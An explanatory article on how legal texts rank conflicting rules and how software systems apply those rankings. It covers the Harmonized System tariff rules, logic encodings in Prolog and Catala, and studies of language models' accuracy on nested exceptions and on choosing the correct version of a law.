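# Hard-coded priority rules and model judgement in language-model systems that apply legal and regulatory texts

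## How legal texts rank their own rules, and where a system can apply the ranking

Statutes, customs tariffs and regulations consist of numbered rules, and often more than one rule fits the same case. For example, one provision may put a duty on all electrical goods while another exempts medical equipment, and a hospital scanner falls under both. The order of precedence is the ranking that determines which rule prevails in such cases. Drafters write much of it into the text, and where they leave gaps, courts turn to a few traditional maxims.

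Organisations increasingly give this work to software built on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to read and produce language. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions tax assistants that compute penalties, agents that process requests to delete personal data, and company bots that enforce reimbursement rules. Engineers can use hard-coded priority, which means enforcing the order of precedence in software outside the model so that the model cannot depart from it. Or they can rely on model judgement, letting the model decide which rule prevails from the text it is given and what it learned in training. Some designs combine the two.

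### How drafters mark the winner

Legal texts most commonly rank their rules through exceptions. The template in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide from the lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives, puts the general rule first, then exceptions, special rules for people or things that need different treatment, transitional rules and, further down, definitions. Killion (2022), however, warns in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for the US Congress, that exceptions in real statutes do not always sit directly below the rule they modify, and that some have exceptions of their own. An exception chain is a rule with an exception that is itself limited by a further exception.

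Precedence clauses can form such chains too. The first subsection of section 22 of the Government of Canada's *Canadian Victims Bill of Rights* (2022) gives that Act priority over inconsistent provisions elsewhere, but the second removes that priority for a list of statutes that includes the Privacy Act. Anyone who stops after the first subsection will wrongly conclude that the Act overrides the Privacy Act.

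Drafters also rank rules by cross-reference. A provision that opens "subject to section 5" gives way to section 5, and one that opens "notwithstanding section 5" overrides it. The Department of Justice Canada's *Alternatives to "notwithstanding"* recommends the plainer "despite" instead, and its *However* accepts "however" as a signal that what follows overrides what came before. A single sentence can do both. The US provision on bankruptcy jurisdiction, which Killion quotes, yields to one of its own subsections and overrides any Act of Congress that gives exclusive jurisdiction to other courts. Killion notes that even "notwithstanding any other provision of law" is open to different readings in different contexts.

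Definitions apply before any ranking of rules. If a statute defines "vehicle" to mean cars and lorries, its rule on vehicles never covers a bicycle, so there is no conflict to rank. In the House drafters' convention, "means" closes the list and "includes" leaves it open. Exclusions similarly remove named persons or goods from a provision and often place them under another one.

Transitional provisions determine whether an old rule or its replacement takes priority. They may, for example, keep the old rule in force for applications filed before the change. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that parts of one law can come into force immediately and others after waiting periods of different lengths. Finding the right version takes some reconstruction, since an amending act usually states only the new wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*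 (de Martim, 2026) describes the task as chaining amendments in date order to produce the text in force on the relevant day.

Most of these devices fail if the reader sees only a fragment of the text. De Martim's example is an item in Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution that names religious bodies and temples but attaches no consequence to them. The article's opening words and the items in between state which public entities the prohibition binds and what it forbids them to do.

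### The maxims for when the text is silent

Higher law prevails over lower law. In Canada, for example, the Charter of Rights and Freedoms is part of the constitution, so an ordinary Act or regulation has no effect to the extent that it is inconsistent with the Charter, according to an archived Government of Canada guide.

Specific law prevails over general law. If a trade act lets sellers refuse returns but a consumer protection act gives consumers fourteen days to send goods back, consumers get the fourteen days.

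A later law prevails over an earlier one. If a 2005 act allows 30 days for an appeal, and a 2020 act allows 60 days for the same appeal without mentioning the 2005 act, the appellant has 60 days.

These three maxims are harder to encode than they look. Linna and Linna limit the maxim about later law to cases where the two laws have identical scope, and add that the force of each maxim varies between legal systems. The maxims can also conflict with each other. When an older specific law conflicts with a newer general one, the result depends on which maxim takes priority. Killion explains that American courts first try to give effect to both statutes. They accept that the newer one has implicitly repealed the older only if the two are irreconcilable, or if the newer covers the whole subject and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held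 that, without a clear intention otherwise, a general statute does not displace a specific one, whichever came first. A programmer who wanted to encode the maxims would therefore also have to rank them, separately for each jurisdiction.

### The Harmonized System

Customs law is a compact example of nearly all of this. The Harmonized System is the international nomenclature for traded goods, and the code it gives a product helps determine the duty. The code's first two digits identify the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading; countries add further digits. The seventh edition, the World Customs Organization's *HS Nomenclature 2022 Edition*, took effect on 1 January 2022.

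The legal force of each part comes from a treaty, the World Customs Organization's *International Convention on the Harmonized Commodity Description and Coding System* (1983). Article 1 defines the System as the headings and subheadings with their codes, the section, chapter and subheading notes, and the General Rules for interpretation. Under Article 3, member countries must apply those rules and notes, and may not alter the scope of any heading. The notes are therefore binding law. The duty to apply them opens with "Subject to", because developing countries may delay using some of the subheadings. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, sort the notes' clauses into inclusions, which admit named goods to a chapter, exclusions, which send them elsewhere, and priority clauses, which settle matters such as whether the form of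 a plastic article counts before its material.

The General Interpretive Rules are six in number. In the official wording, which the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff 2023* (2023) reproduces, they run in this order:

1. The wording of the headings and of the section and chapter notes decides. Titles of sections and chapters are only for reference. The later rules apply as long as the headings and notes do not require something else.
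2. A heading for an article also covers the article unfinished, if it already has the essential character of the finished one, and the article in pieces. A heading for a material also covers mixtures that contain it.
3. If goods still fit two or more headings, (a) the most specific description wins; failing that, (b) mixtures, composite goods and retail sets follow the component that gives them their essential character; failing that, (c) the heading that comes last in numerical order wins.
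4. Goods that the earlier rules cannot place go with the goods they most resemble.
5. (a) A fitted case, such as one for a camera or a violin, goes with its contents if it is suitable for long-term use and of a kind that traders normally sell with them, unless the case gives the whole its essential character. (b) Subject to (a), ordinary packing also goes with the goods, though this is not binding for packing that is clearly suitable for repeated use.
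6. The same method applies again among subheadings, comparing only those at the same level.

The rules form less of a strict sequence than their numbering suggests. Rule 5 operates alongside the others, and Rule 6 repeats them at the subheading level. Under an exception in Rule 3(a), two headings that each cover only part of a set count as equally specific, even if one is more detailed. Rule 5(b) is "not binding" for reusable packing, which leaves its treatment open. Canada settles this with a national rule that puts such packing under its own heading.

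Rule 1 has the most far-reaching effect, because it lets a chapter note override the other general rules. A painting from 1800, for example, fits both heading 97.01, for hand-made paintings, and heading 97.06, for antiques more than a hundred years old. Rule 3(c), which chooses the last heading in numerical order, would make it an antique. But a note to Chapter 97 reserves such goods for the earlier headings, and a litigant's note filed in the High Court of Australia cites this as an example of a chapter note governing instead of the general rule.

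The World Customs Organization's *Explanatory Notes* comment on each heading, list the main products it includes and excludes, and give technical descriptions of the goods. They are interpretive notes, which are written explanations by an expert or an authority of how to read a rule, and the treaty calls them "guides". The organisation says that they are not an integral part of the Convention but are the official interpretation at international level. How much weight courts give them depends on national law. The Australian litigant cites decisions that allow the notes to be used in interpreting the tariff, and argues that the tariff statute, under which the Interpretation Rules "must be used", reflects the position the notes take. The EU has another set of notes for its own tariff. According to the Italian Customs and Monopolies Agency's *Explanatory Notes*, this set complements the international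 notes and does not replace them.

### Definite rules and open terms

Any two clerks who apply Rule 3(c) to the same candidate headings will pick the same one, because its condition is definite and they only have to compare numbers. Rule 3(b) depends on "essential character", which is an open term, meaning that applying it to a case needs judgement. A provision that depends on such a term is usually called a standard. Legislators often want this openness, and Linna and Linna describe words like "reasonable" and "fair" as a deliberate way of giving discretion to the courts.

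Suppose a shop sells a torch and a pocket knife together as a camping set. The torch belongs in heading 85.13 and the knife in 82.11. Each heading covers only part of the set, so 3(a) cannot separate them. Under 3(b), a customs officer has to consider whether the torch or the knife gives the set its essential character. If neither does, 3(c) selects the torch's heading, because 85 comes after 82. The order from (a) to (c) is fixed, and 3(c) is mechanical, but it applies only after someone or something has judged that 3(b) gives no answer. A computer can therefore follow the order correctly and still arrive at the wrong heading, because it or a person misjudged when to move to the next rule.

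### Four designs on one scale

System builders can apply an order of precedence in four ways, ranging from pure model judgement to hard-coded priority. The old painting can serve as an example for each.

In the simplest design, the model receives the legal text, a description of the painting and a request for the code, and it resolves the conflict between the two headings itself. The code may be wrong because the search step that selects passages for the model left out the note to Chapter 97. The model may also receive the note but fail to apply it. Chen and colleagues call this failure silent scope omission, where the model applies a general rule but omits a nested exception. Or the model may use an older edition of the text from its training data. The wrong code looks the same in each case, so the cause is hard to trace.

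Engineers can add the order of priority to the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with the case. For the painting, they might write that chapter notes come before Rule 3. In *HSCODECOMP*, a benchmark of 632 products from online shops, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave some of their systems decision rules that customs experts had written for applying the tariff. The model still settles every conflict, because nothing outside it enforces the instruction. All the errors of the text-only design remain possible, and whoever writes the instruction may introduce another by getting the order wrong or shortening it too far. For instance, they might tell the model that the specific heading always takes priority and forget the exception for sets.

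In a fixed workflow, engineers set up a series of model calls in advance, each with a narrow task, and the model cannot skip or reorder them. Zhang and colleagues built one for the Chinese tariff. It extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about forty candidate headings, and cuts them to about ten on the wording of the headings alone. Only then does it load the notes, explicitly allowing the model to demote a heading because of an exclusion. It considers subheadings last. The engineers decide when each kind of rule comes up, and the model decides at every stage whether it applies. A mistake at one stage passes to the next. If the early cut kept the heading for antiques and dropped the one for paintings, the note could still rule out antiques, but the correct heading would already be gone. The engineers' sequence can also depart from the law. Under Rule 1, headings and notes apply together,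 whereas this workflow consults the headings first.

At the far end, a rule engine applies the ranking. This program works from an encoding (a version of the legal text in code or formulas) and always gives the same answer for the same facts. For the painting, the encoding might block heading 97.06 whenever an earlier heading in the chapter fits. Whoever writes the encoding therefore settles the conflict before the painting reaches customs. Programmers can write such conditions in several ways, including default logic, in which a general rule gives the answer unless a listed exception applies. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) turns exception chains into logical constraints and passes them to a solver, a program that checks which conclusions the constraints allow.

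A language model can also write the rules, as in *Confidently Wrong*, where the system then compiles them. If the person or model writing the rules misreads the text, the system will repeat the error in every similar case. Errors can also come from the facts, because a person or a model has to give the engine the facts that the painting is hand-made and more than a century old. Some texts contain no ranking to encode. When two exceptions overlap and the wording doesn't rank them, Chen and colleagues mark the provision as ambiguous, while a less careful encoder will choose one without recording the choice.

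All four designs also depend on having the right version of the law. De Martim would have every system use explicit, reproducible procedures, rather than the model, to find a provision's place in the text, its wording on the relevant date and the official acts behind it. The model could still interpret the user's question and write the answer.

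## Writing an order of precedence as executable code

A rule engine can enforce an order of precedence only after someone has written it as executable code. Programmers were doing this with statutes decades before language models existed. The notation they choose determines what the program does when its author has left out a ranking.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, spent two months translating most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting program, which had about 500 rules covering roughly 50 of the Act's 73 pages. About 150 of the rules, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team used Prolog, a language whose programs consist of statements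 of the form "A if B and C". To establish A, the computer tries to establish B and then C.

In the team's sample session, a user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts the user to identify Peter's father and then checks the father's status. It returns the answer "yes" and, on request, lists the rule and facts behind each step.

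The encoding handles precedence through negated conditions. Section 11(1) of the Act makes certain people citizens on the day it takes effect, "subject to subsection (2)". Subsection (2) bars anyone who meets one set of conditions, P, unless they also meet another set, Q. Simplified, the encoding has two rules:

- A person becomes a citizen under 11(1) if they had the old form of citizenship, and had the right of abode, and 11(2) does not prevent it.
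- 11(2) prevents it if P holds and Q does not.

The program expresses the chain of exceptions as nested negations. These negations set the ranking of the rules, while the order in which the rules appear in the program affects which questions the user gets first.

Prolog uses negation as failure, in which "not Q" holds when every attempt to show Q has failed, so anything unknown is assumed to be false. This assumption is reasonable for most exceptions, since someone whom no known exception covers should normally get the benefit of the general rule. But it can also reverse a law's effect. Section 1(2) of the Act treats a newborn infant found abandoned in the UK as having been born there to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country, unless someone shows the contrary. One plausible encoding grants citizenship if it is not the case that the infant was *not* born to a qualifying parent.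 If nobody knows who the parents are and the programmer has used negation as failure for both negatives, the program finds no qualifying parent and concludes that the infant was not born to one. The outer "not" therefore fails, and the program refuses the infant citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result.

Sergot's team fixed this by defining the inner negative separately. The definition required that both the father and the mother be identified and that neither qualify. An infant with an unknown parent then becomes a citizen. Covering every way a parent might fail to qualify would have taken too many rules, so in practice the program asked the user.

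*The Treatment*, a later paper from the same project, identifies a more general difficulty. Programmers write only the "if" half of a definition, and negation as failure supplies the "only if" half whether or not they intended it. If the encoding lists two grounds that bar someone from citizenship, the program treats them as the only grounds and gives no warning if the encoder overlooked an exception.

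Conflicts between rules also cannot appear when this kind of program runs, because its rules can have only positive conclusions. "Shall not become a British citizen" therefore cannot be a conclusion. The encoder has to turn it into a condition of the general rule, and so decides which provision takes precedence before the program runs.

### Default logic and Catala

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, separates a general rule from its exceptions. A default is a rule whose conclusion follows if its precondition holds and its assumption is consistent with everything known. For instance, Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts profit on the sale of a main home from income tax. The precondition is that the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. The assumption is that the seller has not used the exemption for another sale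 in the past two years.

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present Catala, a programming language based on a version of this logic that also ranks the defaults. They designed it with lawyers, and its programs follow the layout of the statute, with each paragraph of law followed by its code. That suits section 121, which states the exemption first and limits or cancels it in later paragraphs. An encoder can write each limit as an exception beside its own paragraph without rewriting the general rule.

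The core of the language is the default expression:

(exceptions | condition := result)

The program evaluates the exceptions first, and each of them can be a default expression with exceptions of its own. There are three possible outcomes:

- **A value.** If exactly one exception gives a value, that value is the answer, and the program ignores the condition and result of the general rule. If no exception gives a value and the condition is true, the answer is the result.
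- **A conflict.** If two or more exceptions give values, the program stops with an error.
- **A gap.** If no exception gives a value and the condition is false, the expression is empty.

Section 121 normally caps the tax-free profit at $250,000, but for some married couples who file jointly it substitutes $500,000. As a default expression, the cap is:

(( | the couple qualifies := $500,000) | true := $250,000)

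For a single seller, the inner expression is empty because its condition is false, so the outer one gives $250,000. For a qualifying couple, the inner expression gives $500,000 and the program stops there. An empty exception means only that the exception does not apply, but the program has no answer if no outer expression supplies a value. If the outer condition were "the seller is unmarried", for example, the program would give no cap for a couple who did not qualify for the higher one.

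Catala treats yes-or-no conditions differently, setting them to false unless a rule makes them true, because Merigoux and colleagues take this to be how the law treats them. If someone encoding a law forgets a rule that would have made a condition true, the program therefore returns false and doesn't report the gap.

A conflict arises when two definitions both apply and the programmer has not ranked them. In the Catala code, the word "exception" in front of the $500,000 definition ranks it above the other definition. If the programmer leaves that word out, the language still accepts the program, which still computes the right cap for single sellers. But for a qualifying couple, both definitions apply with no ranking between them, so the program aborts.

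Most programming languages would have produced a number. In a series of if-else branches, the program takes the first branch that fits, and in a series of assignments the last one overwrites the rest. Suppose the couple made a profit of $400,000. With the lower cap they would owe tax on $150,000 of it, and with the higher cap on none. The order of two lines of code would determine which cap applied, and neither the couple nor the tax office would see any sign that the other also fitted. Catala's designers prefer no answer to one chosen this way, although the couple must then wait until somebody repairs the program. The check finds a missing ranking only when a case triggers both definitions, so the error can remain in the code for years.

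Merigoux and colleagues allow for two explanations of a conflict, a programming error or a fatal flaw in the law, and someone has to go back to the text to find out which it is. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes an extension of Catala for legal AI, treats a value as a determinate conclusion, a conflict as an ambiguity in the statute, and an empty result as a gap in the statutory scheme. This interpretation of conflicts leaves out programming errors. Section 121 ranks its two caps explicitly, by substituting one for the other, so the conflict in the example comes entirely from the missing word.

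Catala fixes each ranking in the program's text, exception by exception. Another approach is to state facts about the rules and have the program derive the ranking. A lecture slide, *Reasoning with facts about rules*, gives the example of a thief who is also a minor first offender. The rule that thieves are punishable rests on a statute, and the rule that minor first offenders are not punishable rests on a precedent. Rules from statutes have priority over rules from precedents, so the rule on thieves prevails. With this method, an encoder could write a maxim such as "higher law prevails over lower law" once and apply it everywhere, whereas in Catala the encoder has to work out what the maxim implies for each pair of provisions.

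### A worked example: who may fly a spacecraft

*Confidently Wrong*, by Paul Simpson, John Kozak and Lisa Doake, includes a test of how well computers follow exception chains in an invented statute, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. One of its requirements is flight readiness, and four conditions determine whether an applicant meets it:

- A: the applicant has at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. This is the basic requirement.
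- B: the applicant is 60 or older, which gives an exemption from A.
- C: the mission is orbital, which revokes the age exemption.
- D: the applicant has at least 1,000 flight hours, which overrides everything.

An applicant can be exempt in two ways. Either the age exemption applies and the mission does not revoke it (B and not C), or the applicant is a veteran (D). Anyone who is not exempt must satisfy A:

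if not ((B and not C) or D), then A

A statement of the form "if not X, then A" is true whenever X is true or A is true, so the requirement becomes:

(B and not C) or D or A

This is the broad reading of the veterans' rule, since it exempts every veteran. But "unless" often refers only to what comes immediately before it. On a narrow reading, D cancels C and does nothing else. Orbital missions then revoke the age exemption only for people who are not veterans (C and not D), and the formula is:

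(B and not (C and not D)) or A

The narrow reading matches an ordinary legal structure. In section 11 of the British Nationality Act, for example, meeting Q lifts the bar in subsection (2) but does not make someone a citizen if they fail the conditions in subsection (1).

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, 600 hours, licence, orbital | yes | no | yes | no | pass | pass |
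| Age 62, 100 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | yes | no | no | pass | pass |
| Age 62, 100 hours, no licence, orbital | no | yes | yes | no | fail | fail |
| Age 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | no | no | yes | pass | fail |

The two readings give different results for the 25-year-old. On the broad reading, it is enough that D is true. On the narrow reading, D can only preserve an age exemption, and there is none here because B is false. A is also false, because 1,500 hours do not make up for the missing licence.

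The narrow formula multiplies out to (B and not C) or (B and D) or A. The broad formula is the same except that it has D alone in place of "B and D". The readings therefore disagree only about people under 60 who have at least 1,000 hours and no licence.

The published description of the Act supports the broad reading. It states that 1,000 hours "overrides everything" and that veterans are "always exempt". Simpson's team add that the exemption does not depend on age, and their answer key marks the 25-year-old as eligible. Several of the language models they tested got this case wrong. A statute that only listed three "unless" clauses in a row would be much harder to interpret.

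The choice of notation can favour one reading without anyone having chosen it. Suppose a programmer writes the Act in Catala as a chain, with D as an exception to C, C as an exception to B, and B as an exception to the basic requirement. Under the semantics that Merigoux and colleagues published, the program evaluates an exception before it checks the condition of the rule above it, so D exempts the 25-year-old even though neither B nor C applies. The chain looks like the narrow reading, but to get that reading the programmer would have to write the age limit into D as well.

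If the programmer instead makes B and D two unranked exceptions to the basic requirement, the program will stop when a 65-year-old with 1,200 hours applies for a suborbital flight. Both exceptions give the same answer, "exempt", but Catala treats it as a conflict whenever more than one exception gives a value, even if the values match. In the formula from *Confidently Wrong*, the same applicant passes, because "or" is satisfied when one or more conditions are true. That is convenient here, but it also means that the formula cannot signal a missing ranking.

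### What the engine guarantees

*Confidently Wrong* separates three steps at which such a system can go wrong: finding the legal text, encoding it as rules, and executing the rules. Its guarantee covers execution only. The 25-year-old pilot shows how little an applicant can tell from the result:

- **Finding the text.** The search misses the provision on veterans. The encoder works from what is left and writes (B and not C) or A, and the engine rejects the pilot.
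- **Encoding.** The search finds everything, but the encoder adopts the narrow reading. The engine rejects the pilot.
- **Executing.** The formula is right, but the program evaluates it wrongly and rejects the pilot.

A sound engine rules out the last of these. In the other two, it correctly executes the wrong formula. Wrong facts can also lead it to a wrong answer, for example if 1,500 hours in a logbook is copied as 150. Simpson's team avoided this problem in their main tests by giving the engine each applicant's details as ready-made data fields, and they acknowledge that a working system would have to extract those details from documents.

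This limits what the engine's test scores can show. The engine gave the expected answer in all 225 of the main test cases, but those answers were defined by the same formal rules it was running. The perfect score therefore confirms that the engine executes its rules consistently, but not that the rules match the law. All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, which develops the engine, though they are open about what the score measures.

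A harder test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks written by other researchers. A language model first had to extract the facts from a text, and the engine then applied the rules. Together they got 900 cases (94.8%) right. Of the 49 errors, 46 came from tasks with a single-clause rule, where the engine does little more than pass on the model's yes or no.

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps of translating Catala into an ordinary programming language preserve a program's meaning. This is stronger evidence than any number of test cases, but it too concerns only execution. Heydari and Leowald likewise promise only that a verified program's outputs follow from the formalised rules.

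Encoding does not allow this kind of proof because there is nothing equally formal to compare the code with. Sergot and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where one can rigorously derive theorems from axioms but cannot justify the axioms as rigorously. They developed their own encoding by trial and error. They first wrote rules about who is a parent of whom, then found that a later section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which affects whether the father counts as a parent under the Act. They had to add a date to every rule that mentioned parents.

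Encoding even a short provision requires choices. Section 121 requires "2 years or more" of ownership and use, which the Catala program encodes as 730 days, based on a tax regulation. The program also has to state that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap, which the statute leaves implicit. Sergot's team knowingly departed from the Act in one place. The Act implies that an abandoned infant is a citizen from birth, but the date of birth may be unknown, so their program starts citizenship on the day the child is found.

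Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a programmer and a lawyer write the code together. Simpson's team have legal experts write test cases with expected outcomes, and an encoding must pass all of them before use. Such tests catch an error only if they include a case that exposes it. For the spacecraft Act, the wrong formula could pass tests on hundreds of applicants of every age, with and without licences, if none was under 60 with 1,000 hours and no licence.

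## Leaving the order of precedence to the model

The spacecraft Act has also been used to test language models without an engine. The model gets the whole text, the applicant's details and a request for a decision. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson's team tested eight models on 225 cases of this kind, though not every model on every case. Two of the four sets of rules are the requirements in UK naturalisation law to know about life in the UK and to speak English. The others are the spacecraft Act and an invented insurance policy for building projects.

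Each model received the full text of the rules, the facts as labelled fields, and an instruction to act as a legal eligibility assessor and answer yes or no with reasons. The prompt contained no advice about exceptions. The team ran each case three times and took the majority answer.

The life-in-the-UK requirement is a plain list of alternatives. Applicants meet it if they pass a test, are under 18 or at least 65, have a medical exemption, or benefit from official discretion. Every model that the team tried on it got all 56 cases right. Differences between the strongest models appeared only when exceptions had exceptions of their own:

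| Rules | Month (2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the UK | March | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| English language | March | 43 of 43 | 43 of 43 | 43 of 43 |
| Spacecraft | March | 61 of 68 | 62 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
| Spacecraft | April | 67 of 68 | 60 of 68 | not retested |
| Building insurance | March | not tested | not tested | 56 of 58 |
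| Building insurance | April | 74 of 74 | 72 of 74 | 74 of 74 |

Cheaper models did worse. In March, GPT-5-mini got 51 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. GPT-5-nano got only 21 of the 43 English-language cases right, so weak models can fail even when the rules aren't deeply nested.

### Refusing people who qualify

Opus 4.6 made seven errors on the spacecraft Act in March, and in each it refused an eligible applicant. Simpson's team describe two patterns behind such errors.

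They call one error "exemption anchoring". When an applicant fails the main route, the model gives too much weight to that failure and too little to the exemptions. One applicant is 59, with 1,000 flight hours and no licence. This applicant fails the basic requirement and is a year too young for the age exemption, but 1,000 hours is enough for the veterans' exemption. Opus and Sonnet refused the applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 gave the expected answer every time.

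The other pattern, "exception chain collapse", is a failure to work out which exception cancels which. A likely example is a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours who applies for an orbital mission. The licence and hours meet the basic requirement, so it doesn't matter that the mission revokes the age exemption or that the applicant is one hour short of the veterans' exemption. Opus still refused the application all three times.

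The team inferred both patterns from the models' answers, and the two are hard to tell apart. A model might refuse the 59-year-old because it focused too much on the missing licence, or because it treated the veterans' exemption as a branch of the age exemption.

The team ran each of the seven failed cases ten times to see whether bad luck explained the errors. Opus gave no correct answer in 70 attempts, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. The team calculate, with 95% confidence, that the model's chance of success on each attempt was at most 4.2%. This calculation treats the 70 attempts as independent, but they were ten repeats of seven cases that the team had picked because Opus failed them. The result is good evidence that those seven errors were stable in March, but we can infer little from it about other cases. The paper is also not quite consistent, since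 one of its tables lists a correct answer from Opus in one of three runs on the 25-year-old veteran.

The team then tried to fix the problem by revising the prompt. They told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. Opus's wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but its wrong approvals rose from none to 20, and its score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. It approved people with 499 flight hours where the Act requires 500, people with expired medical certificates, and people on orbital missions who had lost their age exemption. GPT-5.4, which had made no errors before, made one with the revised prompt.

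The advice to check for exemptions seems to have made Opus more inclined to grant them. For a licensing body, wrongly granting a certificate is worse than wrongly refusing one, because an unqualified pilot who gets a certificate has no reason to complain, while a pilot who is wrongly refused does. Still, this result comes from a single prompt. The team planned to compare it with three others, which would give the model worked examples, make it criticise its own first answer, or have it evaluate each route separately, but had not done so by July 2026.

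### Scores that moved under the same model name

When Simpson's team repeated the spacecraft cases in April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of 68 right and no longer made six of its seven stable errors. The team requested the model by the same name as in March and knew of no announced version change. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than in March.

GPT-5.4's errors on the insurance policy disappeared too. The policy normally excludes damage that builders cause in order to reach a defective part. It restores this cover for projects worth at least £100 million, unless the defect is in the design. For projects worth at least £500 million, it restores the cover even for design defects. In March GPT-5.4 rejected a claim involving a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million, but accepted the same claim when the project was worth £800 million. In April it accepted both.

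The team attribute these changes to unannounced updates of the models. Chance is unlikely to explain the changes in Opus, which had failed the same cases ten times out of ten, but it is more plausible for GPT-5.4, where only two cases changed.

Changes in the test software are harder to exclude. The team say they kept the same prompt and software, but the paper names one script for the original benchmark and a different one for the April run. Their software had also previously cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and marked them wrong, so the model scored 3 out of 11 on a set of insurance cases when its true score was 7. They later withdrew a score of 7 out of 11 for GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting after a rerun gave 11 out of 11, and they suspect a similar fault. They could not recheck GPT-5.3 in April because OpenAI had retired the name.

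Whatever the cause, anyone who had approved a system based on the March figures would have been relying on wrong numbers six weeks later. A rule engine avoids this problem as long as its inputs are clean data, but if a model first extracts the facts from documents, that step can also change without notice.

Models had nearly solved the old insurance cases, so the team wrote 20 harder ones in April. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at its low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's strongest model, got 18. Every setup except GPT-5.4 at the low setting wrongly approved the same claim, for access damage on a £200 million project. An earlier condition in the policy blocks that claim, although the rule for large projects seems to restore the cover. Models therefore also wrongly approve claims on an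 ordinary prompt, but differences of one or two cases in 20 are too small to rank them.

### How far to trust the answer key

The models' errors and the engine's perfect score were both measured against an answer key from the company that sells the engine. If the key reflects one reading of an ambiguity, a model that follows another reading is marked wrong.

This may have happened with the spacecraft Act. On the narrow reading of the veterans' rule, younger pilots without a licence gain nothing from 1,000 flight hours. *Confidently Wrong* lists five failed cases, and three involve such pilots, aged 22, 25 and 59, so on that reading the refusals were correct. The paper does not print the Act's wording, but its summary favours the broad reading, which GPT-5.4 consistently followed. The 60-year-old qualifies on either reading, so at least that refusal was an error, but ambiguity could account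 for some of the other failures.

The team wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing what the models got wrong, so 61 out of 68 is not an estimate of how a model would do on ordinary applications, although they report that the same pattern was already present in the first 48. The lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the expected answers for the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them. An immigration solicitor wrote the naturalisation cases, and the strongest models made no errors on them.

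*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) shows how much grading a program against its author's own answers can inflate its score. Bae encoded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, and compared the results with the status that listed companies had disclosed, covering 10,901 company-years. The encoding agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures, and with 89–90% once it included a transitional provision. Graded against Bae's own reading of the law, it would have scored 100% by definition.

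### The LegalBench comparison

Around April 2026, Simpson's team also tested models alone on the 949 LegalBench cases, for which other people had written the answer key. Opus 4.7 got 879 right, Sonnet 4.6 got 871 and GPT-5.4 got only 595. The engine and a model together got 900.

GPT-5.4's low score comes mostly from the prompt. LegalBench's standard prompts begin with five or six worked examples, and with these prompts GPT-5.4 was strongly biased towards answering yes on five of the nine tasks. On one of the five, which concerns contract clauses, it answered yes for 304 of 308 clauses, though yes was correct for only about half. The team then removed the examples and kept the rule, the clause and the question. On the 154 clauses used for scoring, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 83 to 143, compared with 150 for the engine. The team tried this on only one task, and they caution against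 treating the low scores as a measure of the model's ability.

That leaves a gap of two to three percentage points between the engine and the two Claude models. Much of it comes from three tasks whose rules have several parts: hearsay evidence, courts' jurisdiction over a defendant, and a type of clause in loan agreements. On the 99 cases in those tasks, the engine got 96 right, Opus 88 and Sonnet 75. Simpson's team chose these tasks because they suited the engine. The team had also refined the engine's guidance while they could see the whole test set, including the cases they later used for scoring.

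The other six tasks, drawn at random, make a fairer comparison. On these, the engine got 804 of 850 cases right, Sonnet 796 and Opus 791, and neither model's shortfall is statistically significant. But these tasks mostly depend on a single clause, so they are a poor test of exception chains. There is therefore little outside evidence that an engine beats a good model at nested rules.

### A preference for the newer law

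A model needs the right version of a statute before it can rank the statute's rules. China's Civil Code replaced separate laws on contracts, property, inheritance and other subjects at the start of 2021. Courts normally apply the law that was in force when the relevant events occurred, so a 2023 judgment about a guarantee given in 2016 will usually rest on the old law. Courts make exceptions, for example where the Code fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. Simply applying the maxim that later law prevails would therefore give the wrong result in many of these cases.

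*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half of the judgments apply the old statutes and half apply the Code. The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the text of any law, and had to name the provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions the model got right divided by the number that either the model or the court named. A provision counts as right only if the version is also right.

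All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.0% and 1.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% and 23.7%. Each model made between 69% and 94% of its errors by citing the Code where the old law applied.

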